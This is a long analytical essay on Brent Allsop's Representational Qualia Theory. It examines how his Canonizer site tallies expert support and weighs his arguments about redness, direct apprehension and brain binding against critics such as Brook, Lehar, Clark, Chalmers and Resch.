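# Brent Allsop's Representational Qualia Theory and its claim to expert consensus

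## Brent Allsop, Canonizer and how a camp gains supporters

Representational Qualia Theory is a theory of consciousness which holds that a person's conscious knowledge of the world consists of the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or warmth feels. Its chief advocate is Brent Allsop, an American software engineer who founded Canonizer, a website where people sign statements of competing positions and the site tallies the signatures. Allsop offers the tally as evidence that experts are converging on the theory, so assessing that claim requires understanding how the tally works.

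Allsop (born 1959) studied computer science at the University of Utah, with a minor in psychology. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's biographical page, *Brent Allsop*, describes him as a senior software engineer at 3M Health Information Systems and a co-founder of the association, which combines Latter-day Saint belief with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend human life and abilities through technology. He already had his own theory when he launched Canonizer in 2006. *Qualia Theory of Consciousness* (Allsop, 2010), which he completed in April 2001, predicts that people will one day learn the exact qualities of one another's experiences.

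He also organises what he calls the Consciousness Survey Project, a volunteer effort to find out which theories of consciousness researchers hold and record the answers on Canonizer. In *Ushering in the Millennium*, a 2012 talk to the association, Allsop said he had spent many years going to conferences and asking experts what they believed. He therefore runs the site, recruits for it and backs one of the positions it counts. He is open about this, and someone has to do the recruiting, but his overlapping roles are a reason to look closely at the rules for counting support.

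### Qualia, the hard problem and the theory in brief

Philosophers often call the felt qualities of experience "qualia" (singular "quale"), though they also use the word in other senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* shows. Red is the usual example. When someone looks at a ripe strawberry, a physicist can describe the light that reaches the eye, and a neuroscientist can follow the resulting signals into the brain. Neither description seems to include what red looks like to that person, and neither settles whether someone else who calls the strawberry red sees it the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers named the question of why any of this processing comes with experience the "hard problem." In an interview quoted in Kuhn's *A Landscape of Consciousness*, he asks, "Why does it feel like something inside?"

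In the mailing-list post *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better than*, Allsop (2025) called Chalmers's hard problem "just a quality problem". He said scientists have many descriptions of what goes on in the brain but don't yet know which of them describes redness. (He uses "redness" for the quality of a person's knowledge of red things and "red" for the things themselves.) This replaces Chalmers's question with a different one. If researchers matched redness to a brain process, they would know which process has the quality, but someone could still ask why that process has any quality at all.

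The theory consists of three claims. First, people perceive a strawberry only at the end of a chain of causes that runs through light, eye and nerve, and the redness they are aware of belongs to the knowledge this chain produces. Second, redness is an intrinsic quality of something in the brain, meaning one that thing has in itself, apart from any description of its behaviour, and people apprehend it directly. Third, consciousness consists of many such qualities joined into one experience. Allsop calls this joining "computational binding".

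The theory's name can be confusing because "representationalism" in academic philosophy is the view that what an experience represents explains what it is like. Allsop reverses the explanation. He holds that the brain uses the qualities available to it to represent things, much as a mapmaker might use either blue or green ink for water. On his view, two people could represent the same strawberry with different qualities, and that would be a real difference between them even if they agreed about everything they said of the strawberry.

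### How Canonizer works

Allsop built Canonizer to address a problem he saw in the study of consciousness. In *Canonizer 2.0*, Allsop (2018) told the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, that every expert on consciousness writes a book in their own vocabulary, classifies the rival theories in their own way and then attacks them. Readers, he said, conclude that nobody agrees on anything. He thought Wikipedia didn't help because it has only one article per subject, so contributors who disagree end up fighting over the text. On Canonizer, contributors still edit text together as they would on a wiki, but those who disagree can write separate versions.

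A topic is a question people disagree about. The first participant writes and signs a camp statement, a short account of one position, and anyone who agrees can sign it too. Someone who disagrees starts a competing camp. The two sides then look for claims they both accept and move them into a parent camp, which Allsop calls a "super camp". His example of such a claim is that the subject is "approachable via science". The original camps become sub-camps and keep only what the other side rejects.

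Camp statements can change after people have signed them. A proposed change to a camp with supporters first goes into review for one week, during which any supporter can object. If nobody does, the new text goes live, and the site treats everyone who has signed as agreeing to it. If somebody objects, the proposer can either fork the camp, taking along whoever prefers the new version, or leave the statement alone and put the new material in a supporting sub-camp, which accepts everything in its parent and adds to it.

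The week of review gives each signer a veto, which most petitions don't offer. But silence counts as consent, so someone who signed years ago and no longer follows the site remains listed as a supporter of wording they may never have seen.

Much of the negotiating happens before any text reaches review. In July 2012, supporters of the Property Dualism camp were drafting a new statement that attacked a view often attributed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, using shared online documents that anyone could help edit. Allsop (2012) asked whether the camp had understood Dennett correctly in *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish. Dennett replied, and Allsop later wrote on a PhilPapers forum, under the same title, that the exchange had led to a new sub-camp under Dennett's name.

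Allsop openly says that the scheme rewards agreement. Forking a camp divides its supporters and so reduces its influence, and he expects this to push people towards terms that both sides can accept. This helps when two experts hold the same view but describe it in different words. It can also lead two people to sign a sentence so loose that each means something different by it, and the count of supporters doesn't show which has happened.

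Allsop does not expect negotiation alone to settle disagreements between camps. He thinks each camp should say what experiment would prove it wrong, and experimenters should then eliminate camps until one is left, at which point the topic can go back to Wikipedia as settled. He reported in 2018 that data from the Large Hadron Collider had already falsified one camp. In a later forum thread, *Qualia Blindness* (Allsop, 2020), he described what seems to be the same event as one supporter abandoning his camp because of the collider's evidence. The second description is closer to what Canonizer can record, since the site registers people leaving a camp but not whether the evidence obliged them to leave.

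### Who counts, and how the totals add up

Readers choose the rule the site uses to count supporters, which Allsop calls a "canonizing algorithm". The default counts everyone who has signed. Another setting counts only "mind experts", and a reader can compare the two results for the same set of camps. In the 2012 talk, Allsop imagined going further, with each reader picking a couple of hundred trusted experts on any moral question and seeing at a glance how they divide. He accepted that readers would pick differently, since one person's expert is another's "spiritually blind person".

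Allsop did not set a test for who counts as a mind expert, such as a degree or a record of publications, in the talk, in his 2018 account of the site or in his 2023 paper on the theory. William Wallace, a social psychologist on the Extropian list, asked him in 2018 who the participants were and who would vet the data. Allsop answered that the crowd does the vetting, as on Wikipedia. Wallace (2018), in *Canonizer 2.0*, took this to mean that the site is a forum where people post ideas and data, and that it doesn't generate or vet any data itself. He liked the idea of such a forum.

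Wallace had also warned that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers, and that surveyors need a statistically proper way of choosing whom to ask. Allsop replied that Canonizer is not a traditional survey, because traditional surveys look for what people disagree about and he wants to find and build agreement. That may be worthwhile, but it does not resolve Wallace's worry about who is in the sample. Whichever rule a reader picks, it can only select among people who have already signed, so the expert count, like the general one, omits experts who have never heard of Canonizer or who looked at it and left without signing.

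Support for a sub-camp counts as support for its parent camp. Allsop, for example, names Dennett as a supporter of Representational Qualia Theory on the basis of a sub-camp. An invented case shows the effect of this rule, assuming for simplicity that each person signs one camp and counts once.

Suppose a town opens a topic on its old bridge. Five people sign a camp for replacing it with a steel road bridge, and three sign a camp for replacing it with a footbridge. Both groups agree on replacement, so they move that claim into a parent camp, "Replace the bridge". Two more people, who don't mind which kind of bridge is built, sign the parent camp. Four others sign a rival camp, "Repair the bridge". Three of the fourteen signers are engineers, one in the steel camp and two in the repair camp.

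| Camp | Signed this camp itself | Total, everyone | Total, engineers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bridge (parent) | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Steel road bridge (sub-camp) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Footbridge (sub-camp) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Repair the bridge (rival) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

"Replace the bridge" leads with ten of fourteen signatures, or 71%, although only two people signed it directly and no specific plan for a bridge has more than five supporters. If only the engineers are counted, the repair camp leads two to one. The totals also depend on how the camps are arranged. If the footbridge group had set up its camp beside "Replace the bridge" instead of under it, "Replace the bridge" would have seven signatures, exactly half, without anyone having changed their mind about bridges.

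A parent camp's total measures only agreement with the parent camp's statement. It can be large even when supporters of the camps beneath it disagree about everything the statement leaves out. There is nothing wrong with counting this way. A town council would want to know that ten out of fourteen people favour replacing a bridge, as long as nobody told it that all ten favour a particular new bridge.

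### Where the theory sits

Representational Qualia Theory is a parent camp of this kind, under topic 88 on the site, "Theories of Consciousness". *Physicists Don’t Understand Color* (Allsop, 2023) reports that 63% of the topic's 69 participants supported the camp. Allsop writes that these supporters all agree on one definition of consciousness: "Computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness". He kept both the definition and the count in a revised version that September, *Physicists Don’t Yet Understand Color Qualities*.

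The sub-camps disagree about what those qualities are. In the 2020 thread, Allsop said redness could be "functional", "material" or "dual", "and so on". Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. On a material view, redness would belong to a particular substance in the brain. Allsop's usual example is the neurotransmitter glutamate, which he uses because it is simple, not because he thinks it likely. Dualists hold that the mental is something over and above the physical as physics describes it, and the camps called Property Dualism hold that one brain has two kinds of property. Academic philosophers treat these views as rival answers to the central question of the field, but supporters of all of them can add to the same total on Canonizer.

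Allsop's 2012 follow-up on PhilPapers shows most clearly how the functionalist and dualist camps can share a parent. He reported that the camp then called Representational Functionalism, which he now took to include Dennett, agreed unanimously with the significant doctrines of Representational Qualia Theory. He explained that the functionalists simply defined "quale" in a "light" way, while the dualists defined it in a "classic" or "ineffable" way. But the parent camp's position is about qualia, so if its two largest groups of supporters meant different things by "quale", some of their agreement may have been only verbal.

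Allsop told an audience in 2012 that he and the participating experts had given the name "representational qualia theory" to whichever set of doctrines drew the most agreement. A camp built this way will tend to have the most supporters on its topic, because its authors chose its contents partly for how many people would sign them.

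## Direct apprehension and indirect perception

Allsop's case for the theory starts with his distinction between red and redness. In his 2023 paper, red is a property of whatever reflects or emits red light, and redness is a property of the knowledge that perception produces. He calls a language "qualia blind" if it has one word for both, because someone who says "red" in that language could mean a strawberry, the light it reflects or the experience of seeing it.

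The distinction is useful, but defining redness as a property of the perceiver's knowledge assumes a disputed claim. Someone who thinks the quality they see belongs to the strawberry will reject that definition, so Allsop needs an argument for it.

### The swapped signal

Suppose a pair of glasses turned red light into green light before it reached the eye. A strawberry would look green, and a physicist could put this down to the green light landing on the retina. Allsop blocks that explanation by moving the swap to just behind the retina. His argument then runs as follows:

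1. Seeing a strawberry involves a chain of causes, in which the retina turns light into a signal and the brain turns the signal into conscious knowledge.
2. A device between the retina and the optic nerve could turn the signal for red into the signal for green.
3. The strawberry would then seem green, although it would still be red and red light would still be reaching the retina.
4. The greenness therefore can't be a quality of the strawberry or the light, so it must be a quality of the person's knowledge of the strawberry.
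5. Knowledge arises in the same way when there is no device, so the redness of an ordinary strawberry is a quality of knowledge too.

("Knowledge" here means whatever in the brain represents the strawberry, even if it represents the strawberry wrongly.)

The device is imaginary, but there is little reason to doubt that it would change how the strawberry looked. The weak point is the inference from "the strawberry seems green" to "something has greenness". A forecaster can wrongly describe tomorrow as wet without any part of the forecast being wet. Allsop could reply that seeing differs from reading a forecast, because a person who sees green has something vividly green before them, and that green thing has to be somewhere.

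The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this thought into a puzzle about a man called Bertie, who experiences a green thing when nothing green is in front of him. There is no green thing in his head either, since anyone with a green object in their brain is "probably in big trouble". If the green thing exists and is neither outside his head nor inside it, it isn't physical. Allsop's vocabulary lets him reply that nothing in Bertie's brain is green, in the sense of reflecting green light, but that something there has greenness. A surgeon would not see it, because the surgeon sees only the light that brain tissue reflects. This answer is consistent, but it makes greenness a property that nobody has observed in anyone else's brain, so it depends heavily on the argument that such a property exists.

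Academic representationalists solve the puzzle by denying that anything has to have greenness. On their view the device puts the brain into a state that normally occurs when green things are around. The brain then misrepresents the strawberry as green, and that is all there is to the strawberry's looking green.

Allsop's experiment can't decide between these accounts, because fitting the device to an adult changes both the supposed quality and what the brain represents. A better test case would be a woman who has worn the device since birth. She would learn to call strawberries red and pick the ripe ones. Allsop would say that she represents red things with greenness. A representationalist who thinks that brain states represent whatever they reliably respond to would say that her brain state represents red, and that strawberries look to her as they do to everyone else. She couldn't tell them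 who was right, since strawberries have never looked any other way to her.

Direct realists object to the last step. They hold that people are aware of the strawberry itself, not of something in the brain that stands in for it. The philosopher Andrew Brook defended a view of this kind in 2005 on PSYCHE-D, a mailing list about consciousness, after Rakova (2005) asked both sides to check her summary of their positions in *Mild Direct Perception versus Strong Representationalism*. Brook called awareness of an object direct if the person doesn't infer it from anything else they are conscious of, as when someone watches a leaf wave in the breeze. He accepted that the brain constructs representations and processes a lot of information, but he took this to be how the brain makes people aware of the leaf. He saw no reason to conclude that they are aware of the representations instead.

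Brook can therefore accept the whole causal chain. He can also say that someone wearing the device gets the strawberry's colour wrong, and that this doesn't show what people are aware of when they get it right. Allsop does have an advantage here, because he can explain both cases in the same way. A red strawberry seen through the device might look just like an unripe one seen without it, which suggests that the two experiences have something in common. But that could be a representation of something green, which need not itself be green. The swap shows that how things look depends on what happens in the brain, which most of Allsop's opponents already believe.

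### Two ways of knowing

Allsop concludes that we gain knowledge of the physical world in two ways. The first is perception through the senses. He calls this "abstract" because each link in the chain, such as light or a nerve signal, only carries information about red, much as the word "red" does, and needs what he calls a dictionary to connect it with what it means. The second is direct apprehension of the knowledge that perception produces, which he says needs no dictionary and can't be mistaken.

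Allsop illustrated the claim in July 2025, in the mailing-list thread where he called the hard problem a quality problem. Stathis Papaioannou had suggested, for the sake of argument, that ChatGPT has feelings but would deny it. Allsop replied that ChatGPT would then have to be lying, because nobody can be wrong about their own qualia. He included a picture of a bent pencil and wrote that you can doubt whether the pencil out there is bent, but not that your knowledge of it is bent and has "your yellowness quality". He compared such a doubt to saying "I think, and I don't exist".

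Three days later he added that perception by cause and effect could never give this kind of certainty, so consciousness must involve something more. The swap helps explain why he thinks so. An engineer can make someone misperceive a strawberry by tampering with the causal chain between the strawberry and the brain, but could not cause a similar error about the qualities of a person's own knowledge if no such chain lies between the person and those qualities.

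Philosophers have long defended similar ideas. Bertrand Russell held that people have a direct awareness, which he called acquaintance, of their own sense-data, the inner objects that he thought made up the contents of consciousness. Giustina (2023) argues in *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States* that acquaintance, not representation, ultimately explains consciousness. Chalmers wrote in 1997 that there is "something intrinsically epistemic about experience", meaning that having an experience already puts a person in touch with it.

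Still, the pencil example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Allsop draws. It is very hard to doubt that something seems yellow to you, but much easier to doubt that this seeming consists of an intrinsic quality in your brain. Denying that your knowledge has yellowness, as a representationalist might, is not self-refuting in the way that denying your own existence is.

The shape of the pencil is even more awkward for Allsop. It isn't clear what it would mean for someone's knowledge to be bent, since a person can write "the pencil is bent" on a flat sheet of paper. Allsop thinks a brain could use greenness to represent red things, so he doesn't believe that a representation of a colour has to resemble it. He would need some other reason to think that a representation of a bend has to be bent.

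Having an experience also differs from making a judgement about it. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) separates an experience from the "cognitive state" of being aware of it and knowing what it is like. If the two are separate, the cognitive state could be wrong about the experience. People sometimes confuse sour and bitter tastes, for instance. Alex Green, another member of PSYCHE-D, argued that an experience can't misrepresent itself because at any moment it is itself. Brook agreed that an experience has to be itself but said it could still misrepresent itself.

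Allsop could answer that he means the experience alone, before any judgement, but its certainty would then be of little use to him. He wants researchers to find out which brain process is redness, and for that they need people to tell them what they are experiencing. A report of redness comes at the end of a causal chain that runs from the redness to the speaker's mouth, and an engineer could put a second device in that chain. Rosenthal (2023) goes further in *Qualities and Consciousness*, arguing that consciousness is not our only way of knowing about mental qualities because we also have reliable third-person knowledge of them. If he is right, outside evidence could sometimes correct what a person says about their own experience.

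### Lehar's world inside the head

Steven Lehar, a vision researcher whom Allsop names as a supporter, has worked out indirect realism in much more detail. In *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience* (2003), he argued that the world people see around them is a miniature copy inside the brain. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers and his response.

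Lehar begins with the same causal chain as Allsop. He argues that the page in a reader's hands lies beyond the senses, so the reader can experience at most information at the retina or something the brain makes from it. He compares this to a computer with a sensor, where the software can use only the value stored in the machine, not the quantity outside it. He also concludes from dreams and hallucinations that the brain can produce a vivid surrounding world by itself.

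Lehar thinks perspective may be the strongest evidence. Someone standing on a long, straight road sees its edges meet in the distance, both ahead and behind, but also sees them as straight and parallel. No physical road is like that. The lens of the eye does make parallel lines converge in the two-dimensional image on the retina, but the road that people see converges in depth. Lehar infers that the perceived road must come after the eye in the causal chain. His opponents can question this as they question Allsop's swap, because the fact that the edges seem to converge doesn't show that anything actually converges.

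Lehar proposed the Gestalt Bubble model to describe the perceived world, naming it after the school of psychology that studied how people perceive organised wholes. The model is a three-dimensional volume in which every point is either transparent or coloured, and it is meant to turn the flat image on the retina into solid objects in space. As two of the commentators, Victor Rosenthal and Yves-Marie Visetti, summarised it, each point can be in one of four states and encourages or inhibits similar states in its neighbours until the whole volume stabilises.

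The volume must be finite to fit in a head, so Lehar makes its scale shrink with distance. Nearby objects take up a lot of room and distant ones very little. Beyond a certain point there is no depth left, which is why the stars seem to lie on a dome. Lehar compares the result to a museum diorama in a passage that Gómez Emilsson reprints in *Welcoming Steven Lehar as a QRI Lineage*.

He thinks the parts of the model could be folded up or even scattered, as long as their connections let them work together as a single volume, so he doesn't expect the brain to contain a literal miniature street. He thinks the brain must contain such a model because of a principle he takes from the psychologist Georg Müller, that an experience can't contain more information than the brain state that encodes it. People experience a surrounding space with something at every point, so he concludes that the brain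 must store a value for every point.

This is a better argument than the one from perspective, but it depends on how much information experience contains. Dennett, whom Allsop also counts as a supporter, had argued that the brain can store an evenly coloured surface in a much more abbreviated form. Lehar rejected this and accused Dennett of making conscious experience vanish "like a magical disappearing act". Müller's principle also limits only the amount of information, not how it is arranged, and a compressed computer file can hold a picture without being laid out like one. Lehar considered the similar possibility that the brain stores scenes in an abstract mathematical code, and replied that the world would then look like the code. That follows only if experience takes on the form of whatever encodes it, which his critics deny.

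Lehar accepts a very odd consequence of his view. If everything people see and touch is part of the model, then so are their own heads, and their real skulls lie beyond the sky they see. In his commentary, the psychologist Max Velmans invited readers to put their hands on their heads and ask which skull they were feeling, and he called Lehar's answer absurd. Lehar replied that people had once found black holes incredible too, and that the alternatives were no easier to believe.

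Lehar is right that strangeness alone doesn't refute a theory, but Velmans also made a better point. Scientists make all their measurements, including those of brains, in the world as they perceive it, so Lehar can't dismiss that world as a guide to where things are. He can say that the copy is accurate enough for science, but he then needs evidence for the copy that doesn't assume it. *Bursting the bubble*, another commentary, appealed to Occam's razor and argued that far simpler representations would fit the findings of neuroscience. In Rakova's thread, Lehar counted eleven commentaries against his view of perception, six in favour and five neutral.

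Lehar agrees with Allsop that people can't be wrong about how things appear to them. He writes that perceived objects are certain to exist at least as experiences, with the colours and shapes they appear to have. But while Allsop expects science to determine whether two people have the same qualia, Lehar says the question may be "impossible in principle" to answer definitively.

### Is anyone watching, and is it only words?

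The philosopher Thomas Clark thinks Lehar has misunderstood what it is to observe something. In *Killing the Observer*, Clark (2005) agrees that the brain builds a representation of the world, but says that seeing the world consists in building that representation and that nobody then looks at it. People "observe and know the world, not experience", he writes. He treats Lehar's theory as a modified version of the old sense-data theory.

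Clark also explains why the mistake is tempting. The brain represents a self as well as a world, and this makes people feel like observers to whom the world appears. Theorists who learn that the brain represents the world can carry this feeling over and imagine an observer to whom the representation appears. Naive realists can't make this mistake, because they don't think representations are involved.

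The charge isn't entirely fair to Lehar, who explicitly rejects an inner viewer. He says that other brain processes must be able to use the spatial model, but nobody has to look at it. Clark is more convincing when he explains why qualities such as blue seem intrinsic. On his account, the visual system represents a shade of blue by a set of values on several dimensions, but doesn't represent that it is doing so. People therefore experience the blue as simple, and it seems to them that another colour could have played the same role. If Clark is right, we would find Allsop's swapped qualities easy to imagine whether or not they were possible. Clark adds that the colours people experience aren't arranged symmetrically, which probably rules out a simple swap that preserves all the relations between them.

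Clark's account also suggests a reply for Allsop, who could say that people don't observe redness and that apprehending it just means having it. This would remove the inner observer and explain why apprehension never fails, since nobody can have redness without having it. But it would make the infallibility trivial, and having a quality in this sense wouldn't tell anyone that it is intrinsic.

Chalmers (2005), in *Direct perception and terminological disputes* on PSYCHE-D, thought instead that Brook and Lehar agreed about everything that mattered. Brook said that people perceive the world directly by using a representation, and Lehar said that they perceive it indirectly by perceiving a representation, but as far as Chalmers could tell they were describing the same thing. He added that this should worry Lehar, because Brook's position was more or less the orthodox one that Lehar thought he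 was attacking. Chalmers challenged them to find a claim they disagreed about without using words such as "direct".

Lehar replied the same day, "Lehar, orthodox? I would rather be dead!" He said the real issue was whether the brain contains picture-like representations that explicitly encode every aspect of experience. Brook answered that experiences represent spatial structure without having the structure they represent, and that it would be astonishing if the brain encoded the world in any analogue form. So they disagreed about the format the brain uses, a factual question that neuroscientists could in principle settle. Chalmers seems to have been right about the word "direct", though, since neither man thought that people see without a brain or denied that they find out about the world by seeing.

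Much of Allsop's disagreement with direct realism is likewise about words. He can agree with Brook that light from a strawberry starts a process in the brain that lets people pick ripe ones. They would still disagree about whether anything in the brain has the redness that the strawberry seems to have. Learning what format the brain uses wouldn't settle this, because a brain could contain a perfect scale model of a strawberry and still represent its colour with a number.

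## Conscious knowledge as a composite of intrinsic qualities

Allsop thinks a conscious brain represents a strawberry's colour with redness itself, rather than with a number, as a computer does. In his definition of consciousness, such qualities are elemental and intrinsic, and something in the brain binds them together.

### Elemental, intrinsic and bound

A quality is elemental if it doesn't consist of simpler qualities. In *Detecting Qualia*, Allsop contrasts redness with the composite experience of looking at a strawberry, which also includes warmth, an expectation of how the fruit will taste and an awareness of oneself looking at it. He calls consciousness a "bound together painting" and predicts that scientists will be able to break down any composite experience into its elements.

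Calling redness intrinsic implies that no account of how something behaves will tell you what it is like. Allsop's example is "grue", his name for a colour nobody has experienced. He said in Resch's mailing-list thread *Where is Consciousness?* (2025) that he could learn what has this quality and how it behaves, but would know the quality only in the abstract until it became part of his own experience. Yet he also thinks something in the brain behaves as it does because of its redness. The two ideas are compatible if physics describes what a thing does and the quality is what that thing is like in itself. Philosophers call this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and Allsop accepts the label for one version of his theory.

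Binding is the hardest part to define. Someone looking at a strawberry among its leaves is aware of the red and the green together. They know how the two colours differ, where each patch lies, which patches belong to the fruit and what the fruit is called. Allsop contrasts this with a computer's processor, which has only a few registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. The processor can work out whether the strawberry is ripe by going through a picture pixel by pixel, loading and comparing two values at a time. He says a brain compares all the patches at once and works directly on their qualities. He considers anything outside this process, such as a memory the person isn't recalling, to be unconscious.

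The contrast mixes two differences, how many things a system compares at once and what it compares. The number can't matter much, because graphics processors carry out thousands of operations simultaneously and Allsop wouldn't call them conscious for that reason. His argument therefore depends on the claim about qualities, but "computational binding" only names the task of combining them and doesn't explain how the brain does it. Papaioannou, who has argued with him about this for years, said in Allsop's 2025 thread that he didn't see the problem, since a self-driving car combines data from cameras, lidar and sonar without any special binding circuit. The car shows that a machine can use many kinds of information together, but Allsop wants to know how anyone can experience two qualities together. He and the functionalists disagree about whether that is a separate question.

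### Redness as glutamate

Allsop's usual example is glutamate, a molecule that many neurons release to excite their neighbours. The hypothesis that glutamate is redness predicts that every conscious mind will experience the same redness whenever it binds glutamate. A single case of redness without glutamate would refute the hypothesis. In *Why stop at glutamate?*, Allsop (2023) told the Extropian list that he chose glutamate mostly because this test is so easy to state.

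Carrying it out would be harder. Suppose researchers found a woman whose brain used glycine, another neurotransmitter, where other people's used glutamate, and she said strawberries looked red. Allsop couldn't take her report as evidence of redness without glutamate, because his theory allows that she may experience greenness and have learned to call it "red". Researchers would do better to change the chemistry in one person's brain and ask whether strawberries still looked the same, though they would then rely on that person's memory.

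The claim that bound glutamate always brings redness is no easier to test. Neurons throughout the brain release glutamate, including neurons that process sound, but people don't experience redness whenever they hear something. Allsop could say that the glutamate involved in hearing isn't bound in the right way. But until someone can detect binding independently, he could say the same about any apparent counterexample.

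Allsop's 2023 paper calls the hypothesis probably too simple, if only because red has so many shades. When Jason Resch, a functionalist on the list, asked Allsop why he had picked that level of the brain, Allsop ruled out brain modules and anything larger, since people see thousands of points of colour and any one can change. He suggested that redness might belong to molecules or proteins, with binding somewhere inside the cell. But he considered every level possible, even new physics, though he doubted that.

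The theory rests on the more general claim that something in the brain has redness and something binds it to other qualities. Experiments on glutamate can't refute that claim. If glutamate is ruled out, Allsop says, researchers should "move on to something else", but he doesn't say when they should conclude that there is nothing to find.

### Sharing a quality

Allsop hopes that finding redness would let people learn what one another's experiences are like. The weakest method he describes uses a dictionary that matches brain processes to qualities. Researchers would look up the processes in two people's brains and might report that one person's redness is like the other's greenness. He acknowledges that this assumes the same process has the same quality in everyone.

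A dictionary wouldn't help someone who had never experienced the quality, such as a fourth primary colour that some people may see. Allsop proposes finding whatever has that quality and binding it into an ordinary person's brain, so that that person experiences it too.

His strongest method is a "neural ponytail", an idea he takes from the film *Avatar*. It would join two brains as the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, joins the two hemispheres of one brain. If two people connected this way hugged, each would be aware of the whole scene around them, including what lay behind their own back. If one saw colours inverted relative to the other, both would see that half the scene was inverted.

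Allsop's 2023 paper cites the film, but the idea has a scholarly precedent. In their 1997 paper *Three Laws of Qualia*, Ramachandran and Hirstein imagined a colour-blind scientist who knows everything about how the brain processes colour. They suggested running a cable of neurons to her V4, a brain area involved in colour vision, from the V4 of someone with normal sight. Because the cable would bypass her eyes, she might see colour for the first time. They also imagined grafting an electric fish's sense of electricity into a human brain, much as Allsop would add a new quality. In a version with a single brain, researchers would numb the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, from birth and show colours only to the right hemisphere. When the anaesthetic wore off at age twenty-one, they would find out whether the left hemisphere began to experience colours.

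Ramachandran and Hirstein thought that qualia seem private because people have to translate them into words, and that a cable would avoid this by carrying nerve impulses directly. Allsop can't accept this, because he thinks nerve impulses also carry only abstract information. He told Papaioannou that one hemisphere couldn't apprehend the other's qualities if the corpus callosum merely passed signals. But nerve fibres are known to pass signals, so the corpus callosum, his best example of binding, may well be a case where signals are enough.

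The original proposal also has a gap, because signals carried by the cable from the other person's V4 might trigger colours that belong to the scientist's own brain. She would then see colour without learning what it looks like to him.

Resch thinks joining brains would fail for a different reason. Qualia Computing's *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (2015) proposed a similar bridge, intended to make the people it joined one entity. Resch sees this merging as the problem. If someone who loves chocolate joined brains with someone who hates it, the combined mind might love it, hate it or have some third reaction, and at least one of the original people would not have learned what chocolate was like for the other. Allsop replied that chocolate was a needlessly complicated example, and that with redness, the combined mind could be aware of one person's redness bound to bad memories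 and the other's bound to good ones. Resch answered that the combined mind would recall the old experiences with its new brain, so it couldn't be sure it remembered them correctly.

Allsop's hugging couple could avoid some of this, because they would compare two halves of a scene in front of them without relying on memory. They could discover that the halves differed, but they couldn't be certain that each half looked as it had before their brains were joined. Resch is therefore right that the method wouldn't give Allsop the infallible knowledge of another person's former experience that he wants.

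Resch also denies that red is elemental. He points out that red always appears somewhere in a visual field, and he isn't sure that an experience without a location there would count as red. He also wonders whether all the colours someone sees would change if they gained or lost a dimension of colour vision. This fits his view that a quality is a position in a space of possible experiences, where similar experiences lie close together. On that view, redness couldn't be moved unchanged from one system to another, because it depends on its relations to the other experiences in the space.

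Allsop can answer the point about place by saying that binding gives redness its position. The possibility that new colours alter old ones is more serious, because the same process might then have different qualities in different brains, and the dictionary would fail. Resch didn't show that this happens. He cited monkeys that needed several weeks to distinguish new colours after scientists genetically altered their retinas, but the delay shows only how long their brains took to adapt, not whether the colours they already saw had changed.

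### What brain scans can show

Allsop thinks that redness is something in the brain, and that neuroscientists haven't noticed whether it varies between people because their methods hide any difference. Some researchers can reconstruct what a person is watching from a brain scan, but only by learning how that person's brain responds to known images. Allsop says he asked one of them, Jack Gallant, where the colours in his reconstructions came from, and that Gallant replied, "we just false-colored it."

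Allsop explains the problem with an imaginary world in which glutamate is redness and glycine is greenness. Suppose Ann's brain uses glutamate for strawberries and glycine for leaves, and Ben's does the reverse. Researchers show both a strawberry, record each brain's response and label it "red". This matches glutamate to red for Ann and glycine to red for Ben, so both reconstructions show a red strawberry with green leaves. The scanner detected the difference between Ann and Ben, but the researchers removed it when they fitted a separate map to each brain. Allsop calls such work "qualia blind".

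He is right that calibrating each brain against the same pictures can't reveal whether two people see them with different qualities. But the researchers weren't trying to find that out, and their method works for reconstructing films.

Allsop's remedy is to look for patterns that recur across brains, including those of colour-blind people. Researchers might compare responses to shiny red and shiny green things to separate the patterns for shininess from those for colour. In a stricter test, they would learn the patterns from one group of people and use them to identify the colours someone else was seeing, without first fitting a map to that person's responses to colour. If this worked, it would show that the brains respond to red in partly similar ways, which would count against the idea that each brain has its own arbitrary code.

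Matching brain scans wouldn't show that red looks the same to everyone. Standard functional scans track changes in blood oxygen, so two people might produce identical scans even though their neurons used different chemicals. In July 2025, Resch raised a broader problem, saying that even if two scans match, researchers need a theory of mind to decide whether the match that matters is in chemistry, neural activity or function. A functionalist could accept a close enough functional match as evidence of the same experience, while someone who thinks redness is a chemical would ask for a chemical test.

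A mismatch would be just as hard to interpret. Allsop accepts that redness might occur in more than one physical substrate, so two brains could respond differently and still have the same quality. Researchers can use comparisons between brains to decide which theories of redness are worth pursuing, but these comparisons can't replace the assumption that like processes have like qualities, on which his dictionary also depends.

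### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists argue that no particular substance could be redness. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, the person would go on talking and behaving as before, and would still say that strawberries look red. In Chalmers's version, the fading qualia argument, anyone who thinks the final system has no experience must accept one of two claims that seem hard to believe, either that redness vanished at a single replacement or that it faded away while the person kept insisting it was as vivid as ever.

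The argument isn't decisive. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen thinks one can answer it by making certain assumptions about vagueness and the holistic structure of conscious neural activity, although he considers having to make the assumption about structure the greatest weakness of his answer. Allsop instead predicts that the replacement won't work.

Allsop and Papaioannou argued about this in March 2017. Allsop said that if glutamate were redness and someone swapped it for glycine in even one synapse, the whole system would be "screaming" that something was wrong. Papaioannou agreed that it would, because glycine doesn't act on glutamate receptors, and said the surgeons would also have to change the receptors. Allsop objected that this left the system unable to tell redness from greenness. Whatever does the binding, he said, must notice that the new substance isn't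 redness and fire differently.

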